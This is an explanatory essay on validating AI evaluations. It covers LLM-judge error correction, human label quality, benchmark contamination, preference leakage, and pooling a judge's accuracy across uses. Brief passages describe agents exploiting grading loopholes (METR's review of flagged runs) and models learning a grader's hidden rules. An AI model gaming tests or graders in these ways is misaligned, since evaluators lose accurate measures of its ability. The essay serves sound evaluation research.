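The team could have estimated the true rate to within 6.9 points without the judge, by using its 200 labels on a random sample of the model's outputs. That is more precise than the judge's estimate from 1,000 outputs and practically the same as its estimate would be from a million. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than human labels alone. If s and c are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and even at 0.90 the judge helps only when the true rate is between 0.17 and 0.83. They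 measured the accuracy of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and none was accurate enough. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, the inexpensive GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Evaluators can save more labels by using the judge in a method called prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its average score on all the outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests a refined version, PPI++, that also chooses how much weight to give the judge, so a poor judge does little harm. When the judge can score unlimited outputs, the share of labels saved is the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. For the judge with s = 0.90 and c = 0.80, at a true rate of 0.571, that share is one half,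 so 100 labels with the judge give as precise an estimate as 200 without it.

A judge that is no more accurate than the model it marks can also save at most half of the human labelling. Suppose the model and the judge are each right 80% of the time. The judge is most useful if all its errors are rejections of correct answers. Its sensitivity is then 0.75 and its specificity 1, which gives a squared correlation of 0.375. For any true rate t, the same calculation gives a best possible saving of 1 − 1/(2t), which stays below one half however good the model is. (A judge that was wrong nearly every time would save more, since the evaluator could reverse its verdicts, but nobody would choose such a judge.) Evaluators who test the strongest new models with weaker judges should therefore still expect to need a good deal of human labelling.

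Evaluators can reuse s and c for another model if both stay the same, but the judge's average error may change with the true rate. Suppose a judge passes 55% of a labelled set in which 50% of the outputs are correct, so its average error is five points. With the same s and c, it passes 34% of the outputs of a weaker model that is right only 20% of the time. Subtracting five points gives 29%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 20%. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays unbiased when the true rate changes, provided that s and c do not.

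That condition is a demanding one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measures Youden's J, which is s + c − 1, separately for each tested model. J is the number that the correction divides by, and it is 0 for a judge that ignores correctness and 1 for a perfect judge. The study used mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as one of two judges:

| Subject | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
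|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Biology | 0.094 | 0.382 |

The difference in mathematics could be due to chance, but the one in biology is too large for that. Dividing by 0.094 turns an error of one point into an error of more than ten. In the harder of the two subjects, a comparison that used one shared pair of error rates put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that excluded the right answer. The paper recommends measuring J for each model first and, if J is low, treating every estimate with caution instead of looking for a better formula. Measuring J for each model requires some of the work that reuse was meant to avoid. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another remedy, letting the error rates vary between kinds of output within the estimate itself.

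### Whether the human labels are any good

The checks so far assume that the human labels are correct, but the labellers need validating too. Known-answer tests can partly do this. Han and colleagues' annotators studied examples with agreed scores, then had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks before their labels counted. Agreement between annotators is weaker evidence that their labels are correct because annotators, like judge models, may share a mistake.

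Chen and colleagues strengthen the objection. They trained a simple predictor to identify which of two answers was preferred in a public label set, using features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. It could not reason about whether an answer was right. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

| Label set | Where the labels came from | Predictor correct |
|---|---|---|
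| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | The answer's assigned role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | The answer's assigned role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | The answer's assigned role in the pair | 54.7% |

RewardBench's developers required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, so that preferring long answers would not raise a judge's score. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer was then right 59.7% of the time.

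These figures weaken the label sets but don't make them worthless. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with MT-Bench's non-tied votes between 79% and 85% of the time, well above the surface predictor's 67%, so surface features of this kind can't explain all of the judges' agreement. But the surface predictor is a fairer baseline than a coin toss. A judge that agreed 70% of the time would be well above 50% but barely above 67%. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both numbers, along with how well people do at the same task.

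How to interpret the MT-Bench result depends on what the judge is for. The MT-Bench labels record which answer people preferred. If people prefer longer or better formatted answers, a judge meant to predict their preferences should favor those answers too, and the labels are right by definition. The same labels are poor evidence of how well a judge assesses correctness, since a voter may prefer a well-presented answer that is wrong. Chen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the votes reflect such a preference or whether their own account of how labels go wrong is incomplete.

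Better design can remove much of the problem. RM-Bench came closest to chance because its developers wrote every answer in three styles and compared them in all combinations, so style rarely revealed which answer was better. Another solution is Chen and colleagues' pairs of edited sentences, which are nearly the same length and differ in one respect. Blind annotators had confirmed whether that difference changes how far the claim goes.

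This test found a weakness that ordinary agreement figures would not show. Seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected it, such as reordering a sentence, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have. Removing a hedge, such as changing "may improve" to "improves", changed the verdict just 21% of the time. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the important edits. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better. The test also covers only one narrow skill, so a judge that misses a deleted hedge may still be good at marking mathematics.

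On open-ended tasks, even careful labels reflect the judgments of the particular people who gave them. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions that uses expert evaluators and argues for them, acknowledges that a different group of experts would produce different numbers. It adds that extending the results to new models becomes harder once the original experts are no longer available. A team in this position can at least have a second panel label some of the outputs and check how much the judge's measured error rates change.

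Some labels described as ground truth come from models rather than humans. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of judges for coding agents, human experts scored 15 of the 54 items used to check code quality, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. All the agents and judges in the study came from one model family, so the results don't show which faults are specific to that family.

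## Contamination of test items and of the labels used to validate judges

Accurate labels can't validate a judge that learned them in training, because it may repeat the right verdicts without being able to reach them by itself. Test items have the same weakness if the tested models have already seen them. Contamination means that test items, answers or validation labels have entered the training of a tested model or a judge. Evaluators need to distinguish four situations, two of which can arise even when no test material enters the training data:

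- A developer trains the tested model on the test items.
- A developer scores many versions of a model on the same items and keeps the best one.
- A developer trains a judge on the labels that someone later uses to validate it.
- The judge and the tested model learn from related data, for example because the judge wrote the tested model's training examples. This is called preference leakage.

### Leaked test items

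Suppose 30% of a benchmark's items have leaked into a model's training data. The model gets 50% of the clean items right and 95% of the leaked ones, so its score is:

0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.635

The score is 13.5 points higher than the model's accuracy on clean items. Every verdict is correct, so checking the grader would not reveal the problem.

A leak also makes the score weaker evidence about the grader. A faulty grader might always pass the reference answer but pass anything worded differently at random, half the time. Without a leak, it would give every model about 0.50, and a new model would beat an old one only by chance. But if the new model reproduces the reference answer to 95% of the leaked items, the faulty grader gives it about 0.64, almost the same as the 0.635 from a sound grader. An old model that is right half the time and has seen none of the items scores about 0.50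 with either grader. The expected ranking is then nearly certain whether or not the grader works, so x and y in the odds formula are almost equal and the ranking is almost no evidence for the grader.

The same can happen on twenty benchmarks at once, because one large collection of web text may contain items from all of them. The leak is then a common cause of all twenty good results, so their agreement adds no evidence for the grader. Averaging the results doesn't remove the error, because leaks nearly always raise scores. Twenty benchmarks with the leak above would still average 0.635. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suggests that many separate benchmarks should improve estimates of ability by the law of large numbers, even if each has problems, but that works for errors that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

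Leaks can hide faults in answer keys too. A model that has memorised a wrong key gives the wrong answer and gets credit for it. Truong and colleagues look for faulty questions among those that strong models fail, so their method may miss a wrong key that those models have memorised.

Models can also learn a grader's hidden rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents, that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The hidden tests require each voice to stay within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention any ranges. When researchers prompted the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the task's instructions, it included all four ranges. A judge model also checked Kimi's reasoning in ordinary attempts at 63 tasks and found apparent hidden rules on nine of them, compared with one for Kimi's predecessor. If a hidden rule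 is unfair, a model that has learned the rule passes and an equally able model that hasn't fails, which looks like a difference in ability.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test items can get into training data. Developers may collect the benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its problems. They may also fine-tune a model on question sets that resemble the benchmark, or deliberately include the items to raise the model's score.

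Searching for exact copies misses some of the overlap between training data and benchmarks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a judge model that also looks for less obvious cases. It has one label for training problems whose solution yields the benchmark's answer, and another for problems that use the same method with different numbers or surface details. Problems with the second label are hard to distinguish from legitimate practice, since people also learn mathematics by applying a method to different problems.

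Some models have seen far more of a test than others. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four base models, which tend to continue whatever text they receive. Each got a few solved examples and a test question, and the software let it keep writing after it answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including one problem's misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

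*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave models no credit for items they had reproduced, which lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved the model from first place to last. The rule is harsh because ERNIE might have solved many of those items anyway. On GSM8K, the rule cut its score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the published figures imply that it correctly answered about 86% of the items it hadn't reproduced. Some of those items may also have leaked, so neither 17% nor 86% is a reliable estimate of its score on clean items.

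### Finding leaked bug fixes with BenchChecker

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer what was in it. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) do this for benchmarks in which a model fixes bugs in public software. They check whether the software project was in the training data and whether its code still contained the fix at the training cutoff. Comparing the model's fix with the official one is not enough, because a capable model can produce the same fix independently, and a model that has memorized the official fix can write it differently.

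For the first check, they look for snippets of code that recur within the project and contain a word that is rare in other projects and hard to guess from context. They prompt the model with the text leading up to that word and count how often it supplies the word. They then use a statistical test to determine whether the model succeeds more often than would be expected if it had never seen the project. For the second check, they search the project's code, as it stood at the model's training cut-off date, for passages similar to the fix. If the comparison is inconclusive, they insert the code from that date into the buggy program and run the benchmark's tests. They count a task as contaminated if the project was in the training data and its code still contained the fix at the cut-off date.

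Wu and colleagues tested the method on three models trained on a public collection of code. They could look up which fixes the collection contained, so they could check the method's results against known answers. It rated a randomly chosen contaminated task as more suspicious than a clean one about 90% of the time (an AUC of about 0.9), though nearer 85% on two sets of Java bugs. Four existing methods generally did little better than guessing.

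They then removed the contaminated tasks from published results on SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that would take a person one to four hours, the success rates of the top ten entries all fell by at least 20% in relative terms, though there were few such tasks. The leading entry had solved 19 of the 42 (45%) and solved 9 of the 25 that remained (36%). On the whole benchmark, its success rate fell only from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the relative falls for the ten entries ranged from 5% to 12%. The effect was larger on the Java part of another benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, where success on medium-difficulty tasks fell by about 40% on average.

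Chance could explain the leading entry's fall on the longer tasks. The other nine entries don't provide nine independent confirmations, because all ten attempted the same tasks and seven used models from the Claude 4 family. The clean tasks may also involve harder bugs. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, and the training data for nearly all the models ended in 2024 or later, so a task usually counts as clean because developers had since removed or rewritten the fix. Bugs whose fixes didn't last may have been harder to fix properly.

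The overall fall was smaller for newer models, from 42.5% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 5.2% for the least affected model of 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models are better at fixing bugs they haven't seen and the benchmark can show real progress despite the contamination.

### Choosing the version with the best score

A developer can fit a model to a test without training on it, by choosing the version that scores best. Suppose a team makes 100 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and scores them on the same 1,000 items. If their scores vary independently, the best version will typically get about 54% by luck, but its expected score on new items is still 50%.

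If the grader is faulty, the team will also tend to select versions that benefit from the fault. If the judge rewards length, for example, the team will often pick the version that writes the longest answers. Scores will then rise with each release, as expected, even if the answers are no better. Testing on new items would reveal gains that came from luck, but not gains that came from the judge's fault, because the judge would reward long answers to the new items too.

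Image recognition researchers had reason to worry about selection before language models became common, because they had tuned their systems on the same two test sets for almost a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested a broad range of models on new images collected by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models was almost unchanged, and each point gained on the old images went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. If the gains had come from fitting the old images, they should have been smaller on the new ones, so the paper attributes the lower accuracy to slightly harder images.

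Later work on language models partly supports this. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on the original and paraphrased versions of 3,691 items from four benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written items, the correlation was 0.972. The method could detect large leaks. On GSM8K, one model deliberately trained on the test items fell 17 places when scored on paraphrases, and another fell ten.

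Xiao and Cheng conclude that leaks change a ranking only if they help some models much more than others. In their simulation, the ranking didn't change noticeably until half the models had an advantage of about 16 points on half the items. The 47 models are mostly from the generation of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and few had such an advantage. ERNIE's fall from first to last suggests that leaks can now be uneven enough to change a ranking, even if the rule that produced the fall was harsh.

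These comparisons concern leaked wording more than selection. On selection, Kearns cites Singh and colleagues, who showed that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

### Judges that have seen the labels

When a judge has learned some of the validation labels, its measured error rates are too low. Suppose a judge with a real sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.80 has memorised half the labels and gets all of those items right. Validation will then measure its sensitivity as 0.95 and its specificity as 0.90. If the judge grades a model that answers 20% of questions correctly, it will pass 34% of the answers. Correcting that score with the measured rates gives 28% instead of 20%.

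Researchers test both judges and reward models on RewardBench. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce higher-scoring ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained a family of reward models on about 80,000 pairs of answers, and one of the models reached first place on RewardBench. RewardBench's maintainers then told them that some of the training prompts might also be in the test. A matching program found 5,402 training prompts that overlapped with 673 RewardBench prompts. Other widely used training sets also overlapped with RewardBench, and one of them contained 15,349 matching prompts.

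The maintainers suspected that the contamination was indirect. A Llama model had generated most of the matching training data, and it may have learned RewardBench's prompts during its own training. A developer can therefore contaminate a judge without opening the benchmark's files.

After Liu and colleagues removed most of the matching pairs and retrained the two models, their scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3. The program had matched prompts, not labels, so the models may never have seen the correct verdicts. Liu and colleagues think that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences different from RewardBench's, which could explain the rise. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in the part of the data the removed pairs came from, all the rejected answers contained a formatting marker that the preferred answers lacked. A reward model could learn to detect the marker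 instead of assessing the answer, so removing some of these pairs might also help, whether or not they overlapped with the test. A count of overlapping prompts therefore doesn't show whether the overlap inflated a score, or by how much.

Developers can also fit a judge to a label set by choosing among versions according to their scores on it. Liu and colleagues compared eight training formulas by their RewardBench scores, and the best four were within 0.4 points of one another. When later versions of their models scored above 96, Liu and colleagues said it was unclear whether this reflected real improvement or overfitting. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results when developers used them to train language models. This could be because of overfitting or because the benchmark measures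 the wrong thing.

Splitting a label set into development and test parts helps only partly. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 500 cases from RewardBench 2 to develop instructions for judges and tested them on the other 1,263. This prevents the instructions from being fitted to the test cases, but both parts come from the same source, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The judge model could also have seen any of the cases in training. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) excluded all previously used prompts from its own RewardBench 2 test, but warns that this does not rule out contamination in training.

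### Judges that favour models trained on their answers

Developers often train models on answers written by a stronger model, and evaluators often choose a strong model as judge. If the judge wrote the training answers, or is closely related to the model that did, the tested model may have learned a style that the judge rates highly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each serving as both teacher and judge. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs on two benchmarks, with the teachers judging which answer was better.

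The preference leakage score compares how often two judges prefer the same student. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers that student in 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the 50% average in relative terms. If Gemini favours its own student to the same extent, the score for the pair is 20%. A difference in quality between the students can't produce this score by itself, because both judges see the same answers.

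With Mistral 7B as the student, the scores were:

| Teachers and judges | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% |

The near-zero score shows that the bias isn't inevitable. The bias was also smaller when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they were from other series in the same families.

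The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy. The students had evidently kept some of their teachers' style. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Preference leakage undermines pooled confirmation even if no test item has leaked. A student model that has learned its judge's preferred style may do well on every benchmark the judge grades, including new ones. Its results will then be consistent for a reason that has little to do with correctness.

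A second judge is a useful check only if it doesn't share the first judge's bias. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for shared errors among 18 models from six families. They concentrated on wrong answers because independent models also agree when they are right. For each pair, they compared how often both models failed the same question with how often this would be expected given the question's difficulty, and gave more weight to easy questions. When a pair had more shared failures than expected, one model also tended to be too ready to approve the other's answers when acting as judge, with a correlation of about 0.5 on MMLU-Pro. Kuai and colleagues point out that models can also agree because they saw the same contaminated benchmark.

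### What the remedies cost

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists encrypting test files, keeping the answers secret and adding a canary string among the main protections for fixed benchmarks. A canary string is a distinctive piece of text that model developers can search for when filtering their training data. It works only if they look for it, and it can't protect an item that someone has copied into a blog post without it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting leaks after they happen to be consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

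Evaluators don't need to detect leaks if they test a model only on items published after its training data ended. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a benchmark that does this with programming problems it keeps collecting from three contest websites. But two models with different cut-off dates may face different problems, so a gap between their scores may be due to a difference in difficulty. The new ImageNet images, for example, were slightly harder than the originals even though the researchers tried to reproduce the original procedure. Evaluators can run both models on only the newest problems, but this leaves fewer items, and the results can't be compared with older published scores.

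A private test set can stay the same for years, so scores remain comparable, but outsiders can't inspect the questions, answer key or grading code. Users and independent researchers found many of the faults described earlier, including the popsicle prices that GSM8K's grader rejected, because they could see the material. A benchmark's owner can give outside reviewers confidential access, though each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Even with a private test set, developers who can submit unlimited versions can keep the one that scores best, so the owner has to limit submissions or withhold some of the results.

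Rewriting items makes memorised answers less useful while testing roughly the same skill, but it can change the difficulty. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, lowered the scores of uncontaminated models by about 21 points. Without those models for comparison, they would have mistaken the drop for widespread contamination. Their method also missed models trained on the paraphrases, and they could detect those models only with newly written items. Larger changes need more checking. When MaxxBench altered the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, which could reflect memorisation, harder tasks or both. Its developers also had to update the reference solutions and tests, so the grader needed validating again.

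To validate judges, evaluators can collect new human labels on new outputs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used new human prompts to avoid contamination, but its cases are public, and *Beyond Rubrics* has already used some of them to develop judging instructions. Private labels stay useful longer, but other researchers can't test them for surface clues the way Chen and colleagues tested public label sets. Evaluators also can't compare a judge's results on new labels with earlier results unless they run the old and new judges on both sets.

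New labels reveal preference leakage only if they cover answers from models trained on the judge's output. Li and colleagues tested five ways to reduce this bias, using answers that people had labelled. Telling the judge about the problem didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Choosing an unrelated judge would be simpler, but many developers don't disclose which models generated their training data. Evaluators may therefore have to check the judge on every tested model, as Kim and colleagues recommend.

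## Dividing validation between the shared component and each use

Most evaluators don't have the resources to check a judge from scratch on every model they test, and doing so would also ignore what earlier checks found. Suppose a team has measured its judge's accuracy on many benchmarks and found an average of 0.90. On a new benchmark, people label 50 outputs and the judge agrees with 41 of the labels, an accuracy of 0.82. Partial pooling is a method for combining this small-sample estimate with the average from the other benchmarks.

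### How much the other uses count

Partial pooling assumes that the judge's true accuracy varies from use to use around a common mean. The standard deviation of this variation is τ (tau). If τ is 0.05, the accuracy in a typical use lies about five points above or below the mean, so the mean is off by about that much as an estimate for the new benchmark. The 50 labels are also off, because of sampling error. The variance of that error is v/n, where n is the number of labels and v is the variance of a single label, here 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives the new benchmark's own labels this weight:

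weight = τ² / (τ² + v/n)

The common mean gets the rest of the weight. For the team's 50 labels, the results depend heavily on τ:

| τ | Weight on the 50 labels | Combined estimate | Labels the other uses are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900 | Unlimited |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.896 | 900 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.853 | 36 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.823 | 2 |

This scale runs from pooled confirmation, where the judge is equally accurate on every benchmark (τ is zero) and the team can ignore its 50 labels, to separate validation, where accuracy varies so widely that results from the other benchmarks hardly matter.

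The last column is v/τ², the number of labels at which the new benchmark's own data and the common mean get equal weight. When τ is 0.05, a thousand earlier benchmarks provide no more information than 36 labels from the new one, because adding benchmarks makes the estimate of the mean more precise but doesn't bring the new benchmark closer to that mean.

Evaluators can learn τ only by checking the judge separately in several uses. A single use gives only one accuracy figure, which can't show how accuracy varies between uses, and published scores without labels give none. With several uses, τ² is the variance of the measured accuracies minus the part that sampling error explains. Meguimtsop and colleagues collected the necessary data when they validated their misconduct judge, labelling 200 responses to each of five kinds of request. The judge's agreement with the majority label ranged from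 77.7% to 99.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about two points, so τ is about 0.08. For a sixth kind of request, the results from the first five would provide about as much information on the judge's accuracy as 12 labelled responses of the new kind.

Even that figure is very rough, because it is based on only five uses. If the true accuracies follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.05 to 0.24, and the earlier labels provide as much information as anywhere from 36 new labels to about one.

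The method also assumes that the new use is similar to the earlier ones. Suppose all the earlier benchmarks were in English, the new one is in Swahili, and the judge's accuracy on it is only 0.70. Even if the 50 labels show an accuracy of exactly 0.70, a team that assumes τ = 0.05 will estimate 0.78. The team should stop using the pooled figure because 0.70 is three standard deviations below what it expected.

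A value of τ from one subject may not hold in another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) in mathematics of 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's. In biology, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. A team that checked only mathematics would have concluded that the two models could safely share one calibration. In a simulated comparison from the same paper, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and correcting both scores with shared error rates gave a worse estimate than leaving them uncorrected.

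Statisticians use the term "hierarchical" for models with a common mean and a spread. *Skewed Score* (2025), which presents a statistical framework for assessing automated graders, cites HiBayES, a hierarchical model designed for AI evaluations.

### Testing whether an old calibration still holds

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a simpler rule. An evaluator calibrates the judge on one system's outputs, then labels a small sample from each new system and tests whether the calibrated scores are right on average. If they are, the evaluator reuses the calibration, and otherwise either recalibrates or makes no claim about how good that system is.

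They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The calibration held for three of the four other systems. It overrated the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, by 0.31 on average, and the test caught this, though an error that large is easy to detect. The labels came from GPT-5, so the result shows that the calibration continued to predict GPT-5's verdicts, which may differ from people's.

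Tests on small samples often miss smaller drops in accuracy. If the judge's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.85 on a new benchmark, a test with 50 labels will detect the change only about one time in five. In the opening example, 41 agreements out of 50 would narrowly pass at the usual 5% level, so the team would keep using 0.90. Partial pooling with τ = 0.05 would lower its estimate to 0.853. The test is still useful for finding cases like the Swahili one, where the team shouldn't pool at all.

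### What a clean record rules out

Checks on grading code often find no errors. Using an observed error rate of zero in the formula for v would give a variance of zero, as if the team knew the error rate exactly. The rule of three instead gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate when n independent checks find no errors. If the true error rate is e, the probability of this result is (1 − e)^n, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. After 300 checks with no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%.

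Whether an error rate of up to 1% is low enough depends on the conclusion being drawn. The top two models on the first HELM Capabilities leaderboard were half a point apart, so errors in 1% of verdicts could reverse their order if most of the errors affected one model. Lowering the bound to 0.5% would take 600 checks that find no errors.

The bound applies only to outputs like those in the checks. Suppose a team checks 15 outputs from each of twenty benchmarks, 300 in all, and finds no errors. The average error rate is then below about 1%. But the error rate on any one benchmark could be as high as 18%, because only 15 of the checks apply to it. (With so few checks, the exact bound is a little below 3/n.) If one benchmark had that error rate and the other nineteen had no errors, the average would still be 0.9%.

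The same problem affects specificity. If only 15 of 300 labelled outputs are incorrect, grading all 300 correctly shows that the grader makes few errors overall, but the grader could still pass 18% of incorrect outputs. The checks also need to be independent. If all 300 replies end in the same format, they test the answer-extraction code on only that format, so they are closer to one check of that code than to 300.

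### What to check once and what to check each time

The maintainers of a component can do some of the work once for each version, and every user benefits. Other work depends on the items and models in a particular use:

| Component | Once per version | In each use |
|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction | Replies with an obvious correct reading | How many of each model's replies the code could not read |
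| Grading code | Known right and wrong outputs, planted faults | A sample of passes and failures |
| Judge model and prompt | Order reversal, a labelled reference set | Labels on this use's items, for each tested model |
| Aggregation | Artificial results with a known total | Whether the averaging rule suits the conclusion |
| Items and answer key | Expert review | Possible leaks into each tested model's training data |

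Even answer extraction needs some checking in each use. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of whether judges' calibration carries over to new subjects, reports extraction failures separately for each of its eight judges. Out of 320 verdicts, its code could not read 46 from Gemma 2 and 44 from Phi-3, but it read every verdict from four of the others. A rule set in advance gave each unreadable verdict a score of 0.5. An average over all the judges, reported alone, would have hidden that the failures were concentrated in two of them.

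Aggregation code is easy to check once, but each use needs its own choice of aggregation rule. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) ranked 54 models on the ten tests of the HELM Lite leaderboard, first by average score and then by worst score. No model was in the top five of both rankings, even though both calculations can be free of errors. Someone who needs a model without serious weaknesses should use the ranking by worst score, and someone who can choose a different model for each task may need neither.

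The checks done once per version should follow an output all the way to the stored score. Gilda and Gilda built a harness for AI agents in which one program ran the evaluation and another, written in a different programming language, stored the results. A default setting in one program hid the verdict that the other had calculated, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success. Unit tests, integration tests and inspection of the output all missed the bug, and the developers found it only by examining the database. Running a script that was certain to fail and looking up its stored result should have exposed the bug.

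Human labelling accounts for most of the cost of each use of a judge model. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, has the judge score every output and people score a subsample, then calculates how many human ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The design reduces the total number of human ratings by concentrating them on the kinds of output where the judge's scores are less predictable. Extra judge verdicts are a poor substitute for human labels if the judge passes many wrong answers, as *The RAT* (2026) found after adding GPT-4o mini's labels to 200 human-labelled examples.

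Evaluators should also look closely at extreme results in each use, such as a strong model scoring near zero or a sudden jump to the top. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, describes its procedure for checking suspicious successes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which the agent may have exploited a loophole. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores before METR publishes a result. Evaluators should also review a random sample of the unflagged runs.

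### When the version changes

Past results are evidence only about the version that produced them, because a fault introduced later could not have affected them. It is hard to know which changes matter, because a small change in code can greatly affect scores.

METR made such a change in March 2026. It summarises each model's results as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) at which the model should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on about 230 tasks. The curve gives the odds of success on a task of length t:

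odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting code also regularized β, meaning that it penalized large values. METR considers this a mistake because it made all the curves too shallow.

The effect depended on how capable the model was. Suppose a strong model's curve passes through 80% success on one-hour tasks, or odds of 4 to 1. If β is 1, the horizon is four hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.9, the curve takes longer to fall to 50%, and the horizon becomes 4.7 hours. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 15 minutes to 13. The mistake therefore tended to exaggerate the difference between weak and strong models.

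METR removed the penalty on 3 March, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. The correction is small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often extend to half and double the estimate, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty. But those intervals reflect which tasks and attempts were sampled, so they could not have revealed a fault in the fitting code, and neither could the models' plausible order. Running the code on artificial results for a model with a known four-hour horizon, and checking whether it returned four hours, probably would have revealed the fault.

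The case also shows why version labels can mislead. METR had introduced the label Time Horizon 1.1 when it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR kept the same label after the March correction and recorded the change in a dated entry in its update log. It had added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, so anyone who copied that model's figure in February has a "1.1" result that isn't comparable with a "1.1" result from April.

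The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three-part version numbers. The first part changes when the evaluation's design changes significantly, the second for additions and adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. METR's correction would have changed only the third part, even though it changed some published results by a fifth. Readers need to know how much a change affected the scores, and they can't reliably infer that from the kind of change.

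Maintainers can measure the effect of a change to grading code by running the old and new versions on stored outputs. If the verdicts are identical on 10,000 outputs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the share of similar outputs whose verdict would change, and nearly all the earlier evidence still applies. If some verdicts differ, people can review only those outputs. This is one reason to keep every output.

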